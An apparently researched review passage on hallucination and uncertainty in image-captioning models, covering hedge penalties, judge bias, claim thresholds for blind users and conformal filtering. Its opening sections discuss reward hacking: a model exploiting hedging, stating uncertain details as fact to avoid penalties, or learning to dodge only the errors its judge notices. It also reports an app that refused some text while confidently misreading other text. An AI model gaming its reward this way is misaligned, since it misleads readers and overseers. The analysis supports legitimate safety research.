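*ClaimDiff-RL* has two safeguards against hedging. First, its judge treats a hedge as an error if the image clearly settles the matter, but may accept it if the image is ambiguous. Second, a program counts phrases from a fixed list, including "possibly", "seems", "might be" and "hard to tell", and multiplies the reward by

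$$e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

where $n$ is the number of hedges and $n_{\text{free}}$ allows one for every 90 words. A 180-word caption with four hedges has two too many, so it loses 18% of its reward.

With this penalty, hedging fell from 1.75 to 0.89 phrases per 100 words. Accuracy barely changed, with hallucinations going from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80. The paper doesn't report how often the model hedged before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the hedging was an exploit.

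The second safeguard could discourage the model from expressing real uncertainty because it doesn't take the image into account. If four things in a dim photograph are unclear, a 180-word caption that says so about all four loses 18% of its reward, even if the judge accepts every hedge. The model can avoid the loss by choosing a broader word, such as "dog" for "beagle", by leaving the details out, which loses information, or by stating them as facts, which misleads the reader.

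The 160-image test might not reveal this harm. It doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if the judge can't tell from the image whether it's true, so a confident guess about an unclear object can go uncounted. The researchers also don't report how many of the removed hedges were justified. Comparing hedging on clear and ambiguous images would help show this.

A list of phrases is also a crude way to detect hedging. The published list omits "likely" but includes "around" and "appears", so "chairs around a table" could count as a hedge. The first safeguard suits the problem better because it checks whether the image justifies the hedge.

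Another option is to update the penalties during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this for clinical counselling and creative writing. Without the penalties, patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses. The method limited their spread, but it can only penalise a pattern after it has appeared in the model's output.

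### When one judge both trains and tests a model

In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions for fine-tuning and the references for reinforcement learning, judged the model during training, and counted errors in the 160-image test. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, training won't remove those claims and the error counts won't include them. This is a realistic concern because Gemini 3 Pro found few of the errors in its own captions on DetailVerifyBench, although that test didn't supply a reference caption.

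Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini 3 Pro's labels from the 160-image test and agreed with 87%. This suggests that most of the errors it reported were real, but checking its labels can't reveal errors it missed.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 count hallucinations in the same captions. Its counts had a correlation of 0.65 with Gemini 3 Pro's before reinforcement learning, and about 0.45 after training with either claim-based reward. The researchers think agreement fell because the remaining errors were subtler and harder to judge. It would also have fallen if the model had learned to avoid only the errors that Gemini 3 Pro notices, and the correlations don't show which explanation is right.

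Hu and colleagues repeated their main test using DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not used in training, as the judge. PAGER still had the smallest median rise, at 4.1 points compared with 3.6 under the original judge. But both judges compared captions with the same references, without access to the images, so both would miss the invented slippers.

People who look at the images can catch such errors. Two volunteers confirmed 142 of 150 claims in PAGER's captions that the judge had marked as supported. They also checked about 100 sentences that came from the ends of PAGER's captions and matched nothing in the reference. The reward could fail to detect invented details in such sentences. The volunteers judged 5% of them to be false, compared with 4% for the original model. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that PAGER learned to exploit this weakness in the reward.

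## When is one more claim worth making?

A claim is worth making when the expected benefit of being right outweighs the expected harm of being wrong. The confidence required therefore depends on the reader. Someone checking a medicine label may need near-certainty, while a developer collecting training captions may accept many more errors to get more detail.

### The basic rule

Suppose a correct claim is worth $b$ to the reader, a false one costs $c$, and leaving the claim out is worth nothing. If the claim has probability $p$ of being correct, stating it has an expected value of

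$$pb - (1-p)c$$

This is positive when $p(b+c) > c$, so the model should state the claim when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of $c$ to $b$. It is 80% if an error does four times as much harm as a correct claim does good, and 50% if the two are equal. Right-or-wrong grading sets $c$ to zero, so every guess is worth making, which is why Kalai and colleagues object to it.

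An evaluator can also start from the threshold and work out the penalty. To make a model state only claims with a probability above $t$, give one point for each correct claim and subtract $t/(1-t)$ for each false one. With $b=1$ and $c=t/(1-t)$, the threshold is

$$\frac{c}{1+c} = \frac{t/(1-t)}{1/(1-t)} = t$$

A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, 3 points give 75%, 9 give 90% and 99 give 99%.

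The rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose $c=4b$ and a model states claims to which it assigns 85% probability, but only 60% of them are correct. Each claim then leaves the reader worse off by $b$ on average.

### Six candidate claims

Suppose a model is considering six claims about the photograph of the sleeping beagle. The columns show what it should do at three costs of error:

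| Claim | Probability | $c=4b$ | $c=b$ | $c=b/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | 0.98 | state | state | state |
| It is on a sofa | 0.95 | state | state | state |
| A ball lies on the floor | 0.90 | state | state | state |
| The dog is a beagle | 0.70 | omit | state | state |
| Two books are on the table | 0.55 | omit | state | state |
| Slippers lie by the ball | 0.25 | omit | omit | state |
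| **Threshold** | | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| **Expected correct claims** | | 2.83 | 4.08 | 4.33 |
| **Expected errors** | | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.67 |
| **Chance of at least one error** | | 16% | 68% | 92% |

The expected number of errors is the sum of $1-p$ over the claims the model states. The last row assumes errors are independent, so the chance of at least one error is 1 minus the product of the $p$ values.

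When $c=4b$, the three-claim caption is worth $2.83b - 4 \times 0.17b = 2.15b$ on average. Adding the next two claims would reduce this to $0.40b$, and stating all six would reduce it to $-2.35b$, which is worse than saying nothing. When $c=b/4$, all six claims are worth $3.91b$, compared with $2.79b$ for the first three.

The best caption can be more likely than not to contain an error. When $c=b$, the model should state five claims, even though there is a 68% chance that at least one is false. A metric that counts captions with any error would penalise the model for doing so.

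### The threshold behind each metric

A model that tries to maximise a metric also follows a rule of this kind. It would state all six claims to maximise recall, but only the surest one to minimise the hallucination rate (the share of claims that are false). The expected rate is 2% with one claim, 3.5% with two and 5.7% with three. If an empty caption gets a perfect score, stating no claims is better still.

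An extra claim improves F1 when its probability of being correct is above half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for the whole set of candidates is half the highest achievable F1.

The beagle photograph has ten relevant facts. The best F1, calculated from expected counts, is 0.54, which the model gets by stating the first five claims. The threshold for adding a claim is then 27%, so the model omits the slippers. If the photograph had 20 relevant facts and the model had the same six candidates, the best F1 would be 0.33 and the threshold 17%, so the model would include the slippers. The claim would be no more likely to be true and no more useful to the reader. The threshold would be lower only because the model would miss more of the source.

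Lipton and colleagues point out that this dependence on the other candidates can have undesirable results. In the extreme case, a system that can't tell likely items from unlikely ones maximises F1 by accepting them all.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, its threshold for adding a claim, F1/2, can't exceed 50%. F1 therefore can't represent a reader for whom an error does more harm than a correct claim does good. The weighted version, $F_\beta$, can, because its threshold is $F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$, which can reach 80% when $\beta$ is 0.5.

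### Some claims matter more than others

In practice, $b$ and $c$ differ from claim to claim. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six blind and low-vision people about the AI tools they use. One participant would always double-check a medicine, but said of soda, "I don't care if it is Coke or Pepsi."

Higher stakes can raise the value of a correct claim as well as the harm from a false one, so they don't always call for more caution. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o and collected 551 diary entries over two weeks. One participant asked the app whether a piece of cheese had blue mould. The app said none was visible, but a friend could see some.

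If an app that checks cheese for mould gives a false all-clear, someone could become ill, while a false warning wastes some cheese. Suppose a false all-clear does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, and a correct warning does 19 times as much good as a false one does harm. The app should then give the all-clear only if it is more than 95% sure there is no mould, and warn the user if the chance of mould is above 5%.

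Leaving out a claim can also do harm. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to identify products. Respondents rated how often they met various problems, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). The most common problem was an accurate caption that lacked critical information, which scored 3.82, while extra incorrect details scored 3.01. One respondent said a caption may include everything on a lipstick except the name of the colour.

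If omitting a true claim costs the reader $o$, stating it is better than silence when $pb-(1-p)c > -po$, which gives

$$p > \frac{c}{b+o+c}$$

With $c=4b$, an omission cost of $3b$ lowers the threshold from 80% to 50%.

The survey measured how often each problem occurred, not how much harm it did. The false claims respondents described could be dangerous. One caption mixed up canned pears and canned peaches, and the respondent's husband is very allergic to the peaches. Others gave the wrong name for a medicine.

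Garg and colleagues also tested four models on product photographs taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of products correctly in clear photographs, but only 75% in photographs with problems such as blur or poor framing. At a threshold of 80%, a model should therefore name the product in a typical clear photograph but not in a typical poor one. At a threshold of 50%, it should name the product in both.

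### Overlap and limited attention

A claim is worth less if the reader already knows it. After "a beagle is on the sofa", the claim that there is a dog adds nothing. Even new information takes time to hear. If listening to a claim costs the reader $a$ whether or not it is true, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{c+a}{b+c}$$

With $c=b$ and $a=0.3b$, the threshold rises from 50% to 65%. The model would still mention the breed but not the books. If $a$ is greater than $b$, the claim isn't worth making even when it is certain. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed complained about descriptions of a whole scene when they wanted only one item: "I don't need to know there's a table there."

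In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people used Be My AI, a popular app that describes photographs, in a lab and then for ten days in daily life. In daily use, participants typed or spoke a median of 10 words per interaction and received 160. One woman searching for her TV remote wanted the app to say only that the remote wasn't in view, so she could take the next photograph sooner. Some participants suggested a "hurry mode" that would give the bare minimum.

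The same people sometimes wanted more detail. In an unfamiliar room, they valued full descriptions that helped them build a mental map. When reaching for something, they also wanted to know about nearby hazards, such as a cup they might knock over. Preferences also differed between people. A man who had lost his sight later in life wanted exact shades of colour, while a woman blind from birth wanted only broad categories.

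The type of material also matters. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven blind and low-vision participants compared human-written and AI-generated audio descriptions of videos. They preferred the AI version in 46% of the 28 comparisons, particularly for travel, nature and instructional videos, where they valued exhaustive lists of objects, settings and on-screen text.

A description can add detail without adding interpretation. Several participants in the diary study preferred neutral, factual language. One called phrases like "warm setting" manipulative, though she generally wanted more information.

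One solution is to give a short overview first and details on request. Participants in both Sakib and colleagues' interviews and Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study asked for this. It saves time for readers who don't need the details, but the details may still be wrong. In the diary study, 8% of the app's initial descriptions contained hallucinations, while 22% of its answers to follow-up questions included false information. The questions were probably harder, since many were about small text. Asking also takes effort, and one participant compared it to "pulling teeth".

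### When one error discredits the rest

The basic rule holds whether or not errors are independent, because the expected value of a description is the sum of the expected values of its claims. Suppose a model gives a medicine's name, dose and purpose, each with a 90% chance of being right. The expected number of errors is 0.3 either way. But the chance of at least one error is 27% if the errors are independent, and 10% if all three claims are right or wrong together, depending on whether the model recognises the packet.

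That difference matters if one error makes the reader doubt everything else. A participant in Sakib and colleagues' study said that invented details made them "really hesitant". The researchers explain that a blind reader can't easily tell which parts of such a description are real.

In the extreme case, each claim is worth $b$ if the whole description is correct, and the description is worth nothing if any claim is false. With independent errors, adding a claim to a description that already has $n$ claims is worthwhile when $(n+1)p > n$, or

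$$p > \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The fourth claim is worth making only if its probability of being true is above 75%, and the tenth only if it is above 90%. In the six-claim example, the model should stop after three claims, which are worth $2.51b$ on average, compared with $2.35b$ for four. It would also stop after three with $c=4b$, although here a false claim does no harm beyond making the others worthless.

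If the claims depend on each other, $p$ is the probability that the new claim is right given that the others are right. If the model has already named the medicine, stating its purpose may add little risk, because the two claims are likely to be right or wrong together.

### Which errors do readers notice?

An error can only discredit a description if the reader notices it. Otherwise, the harm comes from acting on false information. Participants in the diary study rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, even though it gave many false answers to follow-up questions. Low ratings usually came when a participant could check the answer immediately. Many errors were hard to spot, such as a dose reported as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

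More than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said they rarely or never check product captions with a sighted person. Some blind users have other ways to check. Sakib and colleagues describe one who scans the barcode first and another who takes three or four photographs from different angles. Participants in *SceneScout* (2025), a study of street-view descriptions, compared the descriptions with places they knew. One wouldn't trust a description of a crossing without first touching the pedestrian signal.

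*More Than Just Access* (2026), another interview study, found that checking was easiest when people already knew something about the subject. A participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study rejected an expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because she knew it couldn't be that old. So readers find errors most easily in descriptions of familiar things, which are the descriptions they need least.

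Sakib and colleagues found that when a result seemed wrong, participants often blamed their own camera work or lighting rather than the model.

Showing readers where models disagree can help them spot unreliable claims. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims about nine difficult images. Participants received a single description for some images, and for others a summary of how nine descriptions from three models agreed and differed, with a merged description that included the variations.

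| | Single description | Agreements and differences |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 3.93 |

Showing the differences therefore made readers more sceptical, mostly with good reason. This scepticism should reduce the harm from a false claim, since readers are less likely to act on it, but showing the differences also gives them more to listen to.

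Wording also affected trust. When participants had only one description, they flagged it most often for lacking detail (13 of 24 flags), then for tentative wording (5 of 24). One participant considered a chart description very reliable because it sounded factual and had no words like "perhaps", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. A confident false detail can therefore make a description seem more trustworthy.

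Tentative wording can make readers less likely to accept errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a different setting, where people decided whether to accept moves suggested by an AI. Tentative wording lowered the AI's perceived confidence by 27 points and acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, though the drop in acceptance was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

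A claim can be worth making at a lower probability if a hedge leads readers to check it before acting on it. Suppose "probably a beagle" reduces the harm from an error, $c$, from $4b$ to $2b$ and leaves the value of a correct claim, $b$, unchanged. The threshold falls from 80% to 67%, so a model that is 70% confident in the breed can mention it. But if readers also give the claim less weight when it is true, $b$ falls too, and the hedge lowers the threshold only if $c$ falls by a larger proportion.

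Some participants in the diary study wanted the app to give its best guess with a caveat instead of leaving things out. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that the app often did the opposite of what a reader would need, declining to read some text because the content seemed sensitive but giving confident answers about unreadable text.

### Captions for training another model

A developer who generates captions to train another model may have a much lower threshold for adding a claim. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* contrasts such a developer, who may tolerate errors to get more detail, with a visually impaired user who needs precision. The paper doesn't measure this tolerance, but the assumption is plausible because nobody acts directly on a training caption, and random errors may partly cancel out over many examples. Systematic errors won't cancel out, because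 the new model can learn them. Yue and colleagues found that overly detailed captions can also teach a model to keep writing after it has run out of things it can see.

The paper's results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs can help in choosing a setting. Lowering the weight $w$ makes captions mention more objects but also increases the error rate. The table gives estimates of how many correct and false mentions each step adds per 100 objects present. These are rough because they are calculated from the published error rates and coverage, and treat every mention as a different object.

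| Change in $w$ | Extra correct | Extra false | Share of extra mentions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 78% |
| 0.75 to 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 56% |
| 0.25 to 0 | 3.7 | 20.4 | 15% |

A step is worth taking if its value in the last column is above the user's threshold. A blind reader with a threshold of 80% should stay at $w=1$, while someone with a threshold of 50% should choose $w=0.25$. The overall error rate at $w=0.25$ is only 7.7%, even though almost half of the mentions added by the last step were false.

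A developer with a threshold of 20% should also stop at $w=0.25$. Lowering $w$ to 0 makes sense only if the benefit of a correct mention is at least five or six times the harm of a false one.

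## Can a model remove its doubtful claims with a guaranteed error rate?

A model can remove its doubtful claims with a guaranteed error rate, but this usually removes a lot of correct detail too, and the guarantee holds on average over many images, not for any one description. A rule like "state only claims that are at least 80% likely" needs calibrated confidence, which models often lack. *Conformal filtering* works without it by using labelled examples to find a score threshold that meets an error target, then deleting every claim that scores below it.

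### Where a confidence score comes from

A filter needs a score for each claim that tends to be higher when the claim is true. There are five common sources:

- the probability that the captioning model gives to the words of the claim when it has the image
- the difference between that probability and the one it gives with a blank image or no image
- the similarity between the claim and the image according to a separate image-text matching model, such as CLIP
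- the probability of "yes" when the model has to say whether the claim is true
- the confidence that the model states in words, such as "90% sure"

To test a score, researchers take pairs of one true and one false claim and count how often the true one scores higher. A score no better than chance ranks the true claim higher in 50% of pairs. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) compared three kinds of score on descriptions of COCO photographs. The claims covered objects, attributes, positions, actions and counts.

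| Model | CLIP | Token probability | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 63.1% | 61.1% | 81.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52.3% | 55.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 51.9% | 53.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.2% | 57.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.6% | 60.5% | 69.9% |

Asking the model about each claim works best for all five models. CLIP is barely better than chance for every model except LLaVA-1.5. Asking works less well for Qwen3-VL than for LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because the errors a stronger model still makes are ones it can't detect.

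All of these scores work better for objects than for other details. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, tested four of them on 360 claims that an object was present, and the four got between 77% and 81% of pairs right. The best was the difference between the real image and a blank one. That score got only 50% to 58% right for colours, counts, relative sizes and whether one thing was above another.

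*CLOSE* asked models "Is there an X in this image?" about objects in their own captions. When a real object was paired with an invented one, the probability of "yes" was higher for the real object in 90% to 95% of pairs. However, the models still answered "yes" for 38% to 56% of the objects they had invented.

### Good ranking and good calibration

A score can rank claims well without being calibrated. To reject 35% of object mentions, *CLOSE* needed a threshold of 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5's probability of "yes" but 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL-8B's. A fixed rule like "keep anything above 80%" would therefore remove very different shares of the two models' claims.

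A score can also look calibrated and be useless for filtering. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on multiple-choice questions about 100 photographs of food, with 18 kinds and degrees of image damage. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% throughout. Rescaling it cut the calibration error on undamaged photographs from 9% to 0.2%, because a constant score is calibrated whenever it equals the model's average accuracy, even though it can't show which answers are wrong.

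Token probability was more informative than stated confidence. On photographs with heavy glare, where the model got 13% of answers wrong, token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 91% of pairs, while stated confidence did so in 69%. On very dark photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but the model still stated 87% confidence on average, and its token probabilities hardly changed. These results come from one small model and few errors per condition.

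*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that one training method lowered calibration error without tying the model's stated confidence more closely to its reasoning. The connection between the two was weakest for visual evidence.

The best-calibrated scores come from classifiers trained on labelled examples. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) trained a small classifier to spot invented objects from signals such as the object's position in the caption, the model's attention to the image and its token probabilities. The calibration error was 0.8% to 2.0% for four models from 2023. But the classifier covers only objects, and it may have learned some of CHAIR's mistakes because its labels came from CHAIR. For claims in long text answers, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that most scores were moderately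 calibrated at best, with calibration errors rarely below 10%.

### How conformal filtering works

*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal filtering from text to images. Its system, ConfLVLM, corrects a finished description much as CapMAS does. It splits the description into claims, scores each one with a method such as CLIP, deletes every claim that doesn't score above a threshold and merges the rest into a new description. It differs from CapMAS mainly in how it sets the threshold.

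The threshold comes from a separate set of descriptions whose claims someone has already labelled true or false. For each of these descriptions, the program finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims, which is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. It then sorts these values from lowest to highest. If there are $n$ descriptions and the user accepts errors in a share $\alpha$ of responses, the program uses the value at position

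$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose there are nine labelled descriptions, and their highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0.10, 0.18, 0.25, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.51, 0.60 and 0.93. If the user accepts errors in 20% of responses, $k$ is 8 and the threshold is 0.60. Here is what happens to six claims about the sleeping beagle:

| Claim | Score | Errors in 20% of responses (threshold 0.60) | Errors in 10% of responses (threshold 0.93) |
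|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | 0.98 | keep | keep |
| It is on a sofa | 0.95 | keep | keep |
| A ball lies on the floor | 0.90 | keep | delete |
| The dog is a beagle | 0.70 | keep | delete |
| Two books are on the table | 0.55 | delete | delete |
| Slippers lie by the ball | 0.25 | delete | delete |

The stricter target leaves "A dog on a sofa". A system could also weaken a doubtful claim, for example to "some books", instead of deleting it.

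The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked together. There is an 80% chance that it falls in the lowest eight, and then the filter removes every false claim. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{no false claim remains}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

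This holds however bad the score is, because a bad score only raises the threshold and causes more deletions. But the new cases must resemble the labelled ones. Technically, the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order, including the position of the new one, carries no information.

### What ConfLVLM removed

Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 COCO photographs, using 400 to set the threshold and 100 to test it, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. GPT-4o labelled the claims, and CLIP scored them. The target was errors in at most 10% of responses.

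The paper's detailed results show that 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's responses contained at least one error before filtering. The abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the error rate of the model's claims when reporting that filtering cut that rate to 10.0%. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Responses with an error, before | After | False claims removed | Deleted claims that were false |
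|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 95.3% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 94.5% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 93.6% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 85.0% | 5% |

The filter came close to its target for every model, but mainly by deleting many claims, most of which were true. For GPT-4o-mini, about 19 of every 20 deleted claims were correct. The paper's results for random deletion imply that about 5% of all GPT-4o-mini's claims were false, so the deleted claims were hardly more likely to be false than the average claim.

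ConfLVLM can guarantee an error rate because its loss function scores an empty answer as perfect, so a system that deleted every claim would meet any target. Li and colleagues say they measure only factuality, not omissions.

Empty answers also make the remaining descriptions look safer than they are. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that ConfLVLM left 57% of LLaVA-1.5's responses empty. An empty response can't contain an error, so the 10.2% of responses with an error were all among the other 43%. This means that about 24% of the non-empty descriptions contained an error.

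Chen, Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in text answers based on reference documents (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, 2026). They suggest also reporting how many outputs are not empty and how many of those are free of errors.

Users can keep more detail by tolerating some errors. ConfLVLM counts an invented object as 3 points and any other error as 1. When Li and colleagues allowed up to 3 points per response, the median description from Llama-3.2-Vision kept four claims. Before filtering, three-quarters of the model's descriptions had at least ten.

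### The price of a 5% error rate

Xu and colleagues measured how many claims had to be dropped to reach a given error rate, using claims about objects, which are the easiest to check. They took 1,440 claims, half true and half false, and scored each by comparing LLaVA-1.5's token probabilities for the real image and a blank one. They had to drop 82% of the claims to get the error rate among the remaining claims down to 5%, and 60% to get it down to 20%.

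Half of these claims are false, so a perfect filter would keep 50 of every 100. This filter kept 18, of which about 17 were true, so it removed about 33 of the 50 true claims.

The 82% is also too low for a guarantee, because the researchers found that threshold by looking at the labels for the same claims. To get a guarantee, they fixed 17 thresholds in advance. For each one, they counted the errors among the labelled claims it kept and calculated a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. They then used the lowest threshold whose limit met the target. In a test on 3,000 claims, each about a different image, this method kept 14% of claims at a target error rate of 5% and 23% at a target of 10%.

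### Looking again before deleting

Xu and colleagues built BCEA (Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition), a system that rechecks claims with borderline scores. The model scores each of these claims again on five overlapping crops of the image, and the claim keeps its highest score. In one example, which used crops chosen by CLIP, "there is a kite" scored 0.08 on the whole image, below the threshold of 0.16, and 1.30 on a crop around the kite.

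The system can't keep using the old threshold after this second look. Taking the highest of six scores can only raise a claim's score. False claims can score higher too, because a crop may contain something that resembles the missing object, so more of them can pass the old threshold. When the researchers reused that threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data.

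The solution is to give the labelled claims the same second look and set the threshold from their new scores. In the kite example, the threshold rises from 0.16 to 0.49, which the claim about the kite still passes easily. The rule for which claims get a second look must also be chosen without using the labelled examples.

The table shows the share of the 3,000 object claims that each version kept:

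| Target error rate | No second look | Second look at every claim | Second look at borderline claims | Old threshold reused (no guarantee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 7% | 6% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 32% | 60% |
| 20% | 28% | 41% | 42% | 80% |

Looking again at borderline claims helps at the 10% and 20% targets but hurts at 5%. The researchers say it hurts at 5% because this version chooses among more possible rules and so needs a stricter statistical correction.

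They also tested one object claim chosen at random from each of 1,563 captions written by LLaVA-1.5, and 20.6% of these claims were false. With a guaranteed error rate below 10%, BCEA kept 34% of the claims, compared with 24% without the second look. At a 5% target, neither version kept any claims. At 20%, which was almost the original error rate, the two versions kept 74% and 75%, respectively.

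Halving the error rate therefore meant deleting two-thirds of the claims, even with the second look. Some of these deletions were due to the strict guarantee. A version without it kept 67% of the claims at the 10% target, but exceeded the target in 17% of the splits. More labelled examples should narrow the gap between the two versions.

Cropping doesn't help with every kind of claim. A better test of whether one object is to the left of another compares the claim's probability on the original image and on a mirror image, where a true claim becomes false. This got 77% of pairs right, up from 57% with the blank-image score. Turning the image upside down to check "above" and "below" didn't work, probably because models rarely see such images. None of the methods tested worked for colours or counts. A strict filter based on these scores would delete the sofa's colour and the number of books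 even if the photograph showed them clearly.

### Letting the model check its own claims

IntroConformal, the system from Atabuzzaman and colleagues, uses a better score, which is the captioning model's probability of answering "yes" when prompted with whether a claim is true. This takes one extra run of the model per claim and requires access to its token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

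The system controls the average share of false claims in a response, counting an empty response as zero. The researchers aimed for an average of 10% but could only guarantee 17%. The system chooses from up to 20,000 thresholds, so many that some could pass by luck.

The table shows how many COCO descriptions ended up empty under the same procedure with two different scores, and how accurate the deletions were with the better one:

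| Model | Empty, token probability | Empty, probability of "yes" | Deleted claims that were false, probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74% | 25% | 41% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64% | 23% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 64% | 13% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12% | 0% | 12% |

The better score greatly reduced the number of empty descriptions, and the average share of false claims stayed between 3.6% and 6.5%. But most of the deleted claims were still true, including nearly nine in ten of those deleted from Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions. The paper also reports that 25% of LLaVA-1.5's responses were empty with IntroConformal, compared with 57% with ConfLVLM. That comparison is less fair because ConfLVLM has the stricter goal of removing every error from 90% of responses.

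The advantage did not hold on photographs of birds, cars and dogs that required fine distinctions, where using the probability of "yes" left 78% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions empty, compared with 61% for ConfLVLM.

### What each guarantee promises

A "10% error rate" means different things in ConfLVLM, IntroConformal and BCEA. For example, two systems might each describe 100 photographs. System A returns 90 empty responses and 10 that each consist of one false claim. System B returns 100 responses that each contain nine true claims and one false one.

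| Guarantee | Meaning of a 10% target | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (ConfLVLM) | At least 90% of responses have no errors | passes | fails |
| Average (IntroConformal) | The share of false claims in a response averages at most 10% | passes | passes |
| Per claim (BCEA) | At most 10% of all the claims kept are false | fails | passes |

Every claim System A keeps is false, but it passes two of the three tests. Atabuzzaman and colleagues say their 17% bound is equivalent to at least 83% of the kept claims being true. System A shows that this doesn't follow when some responses are empty.

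A per-response guarantee suits readers when one error would spoil the whole description, provided the system also reports how often it returns nothing. A per-claim guarantee is more informative about what the reader receives, but long descriptions will still often contain an error. BCEA has also been certified for only one claim per image, because claims about the same image aren't independent.

*CLOSE* controls the share of object mentions it rejects, not an error rate. Rejecting 20% of LLaVA-1.5's mentions cut invented objects from 431 to 183 and lost 50 of the 1,232 real ones. Rejecting 50% cut invented objects to 19 but lost 412 real ones. The additional rejections therefore removed more than twice as many real objects (362) as invented ones (164).

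None of these guarantees applies to a particular photograph. Suppose 90% of photographs are clear and 10% are dark, and a filter leaves an error in 5% of descriptions of the clear ones and 55% of descriptions of the dark ones. The overall rate is 10%, but someone who often takes photographs in poor light will get descriptions with errors much more often. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about groups of patients. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes Cherian and colleagues' extension for text, which provides guarantees for subgroups of prompts.

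### When new cases or labels are different

The guarantee can fail if users start taking different kinds of photographs or a developer updates the model. Chen and colleagues found that it failed for text when the new questions differed from the labelled ones or when the researchers added misleading material. Collecting new labelled examples and recalculating the threshold can restore the guarantee.

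The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels used to set IntroConformal's threshold for LLaVA-1.5. The actual error rate fell because mislabelled true claims pushed the threshold up, but the share of empty responses rose from 25% to 54%. Systematic mistakes by the judge model that labels the examples are more dangerous, because they can make the filter appear to meet its target when it doesn't.

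A system can also keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) does this for text questions, using a thumbs up or down from the user after each answer. The method limits how far the error rate among the answers given can exceed the target, and this excess shrinks over time even if the questions change. But it relies on users noticing errors, which blind users often can't do.

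## Should an uncertain model be less specific rather than silent?

An uncertain model should often be less specific rather than silent. It may have low confidence that a dog is a beagle but high confidence that it's a dog, and calling it a dog keeps information that a conformal filter would delete. In tests on factual text, replacing doubtful claims with weaker ones usually kept more information at the same error rate than deleting them. But weakening can't fix a claim about something that isn't in the source, and weakening a claim too much makes it useless even if it's true.

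### Why a weaker claim is safer

Every photograph of a beagle is also a photograph of a dog. In general, if claim $A$ implies claim $B$, then $B$ is true whenever $A$ is, and perhaps in other cases too:

$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \ge P(A)$$

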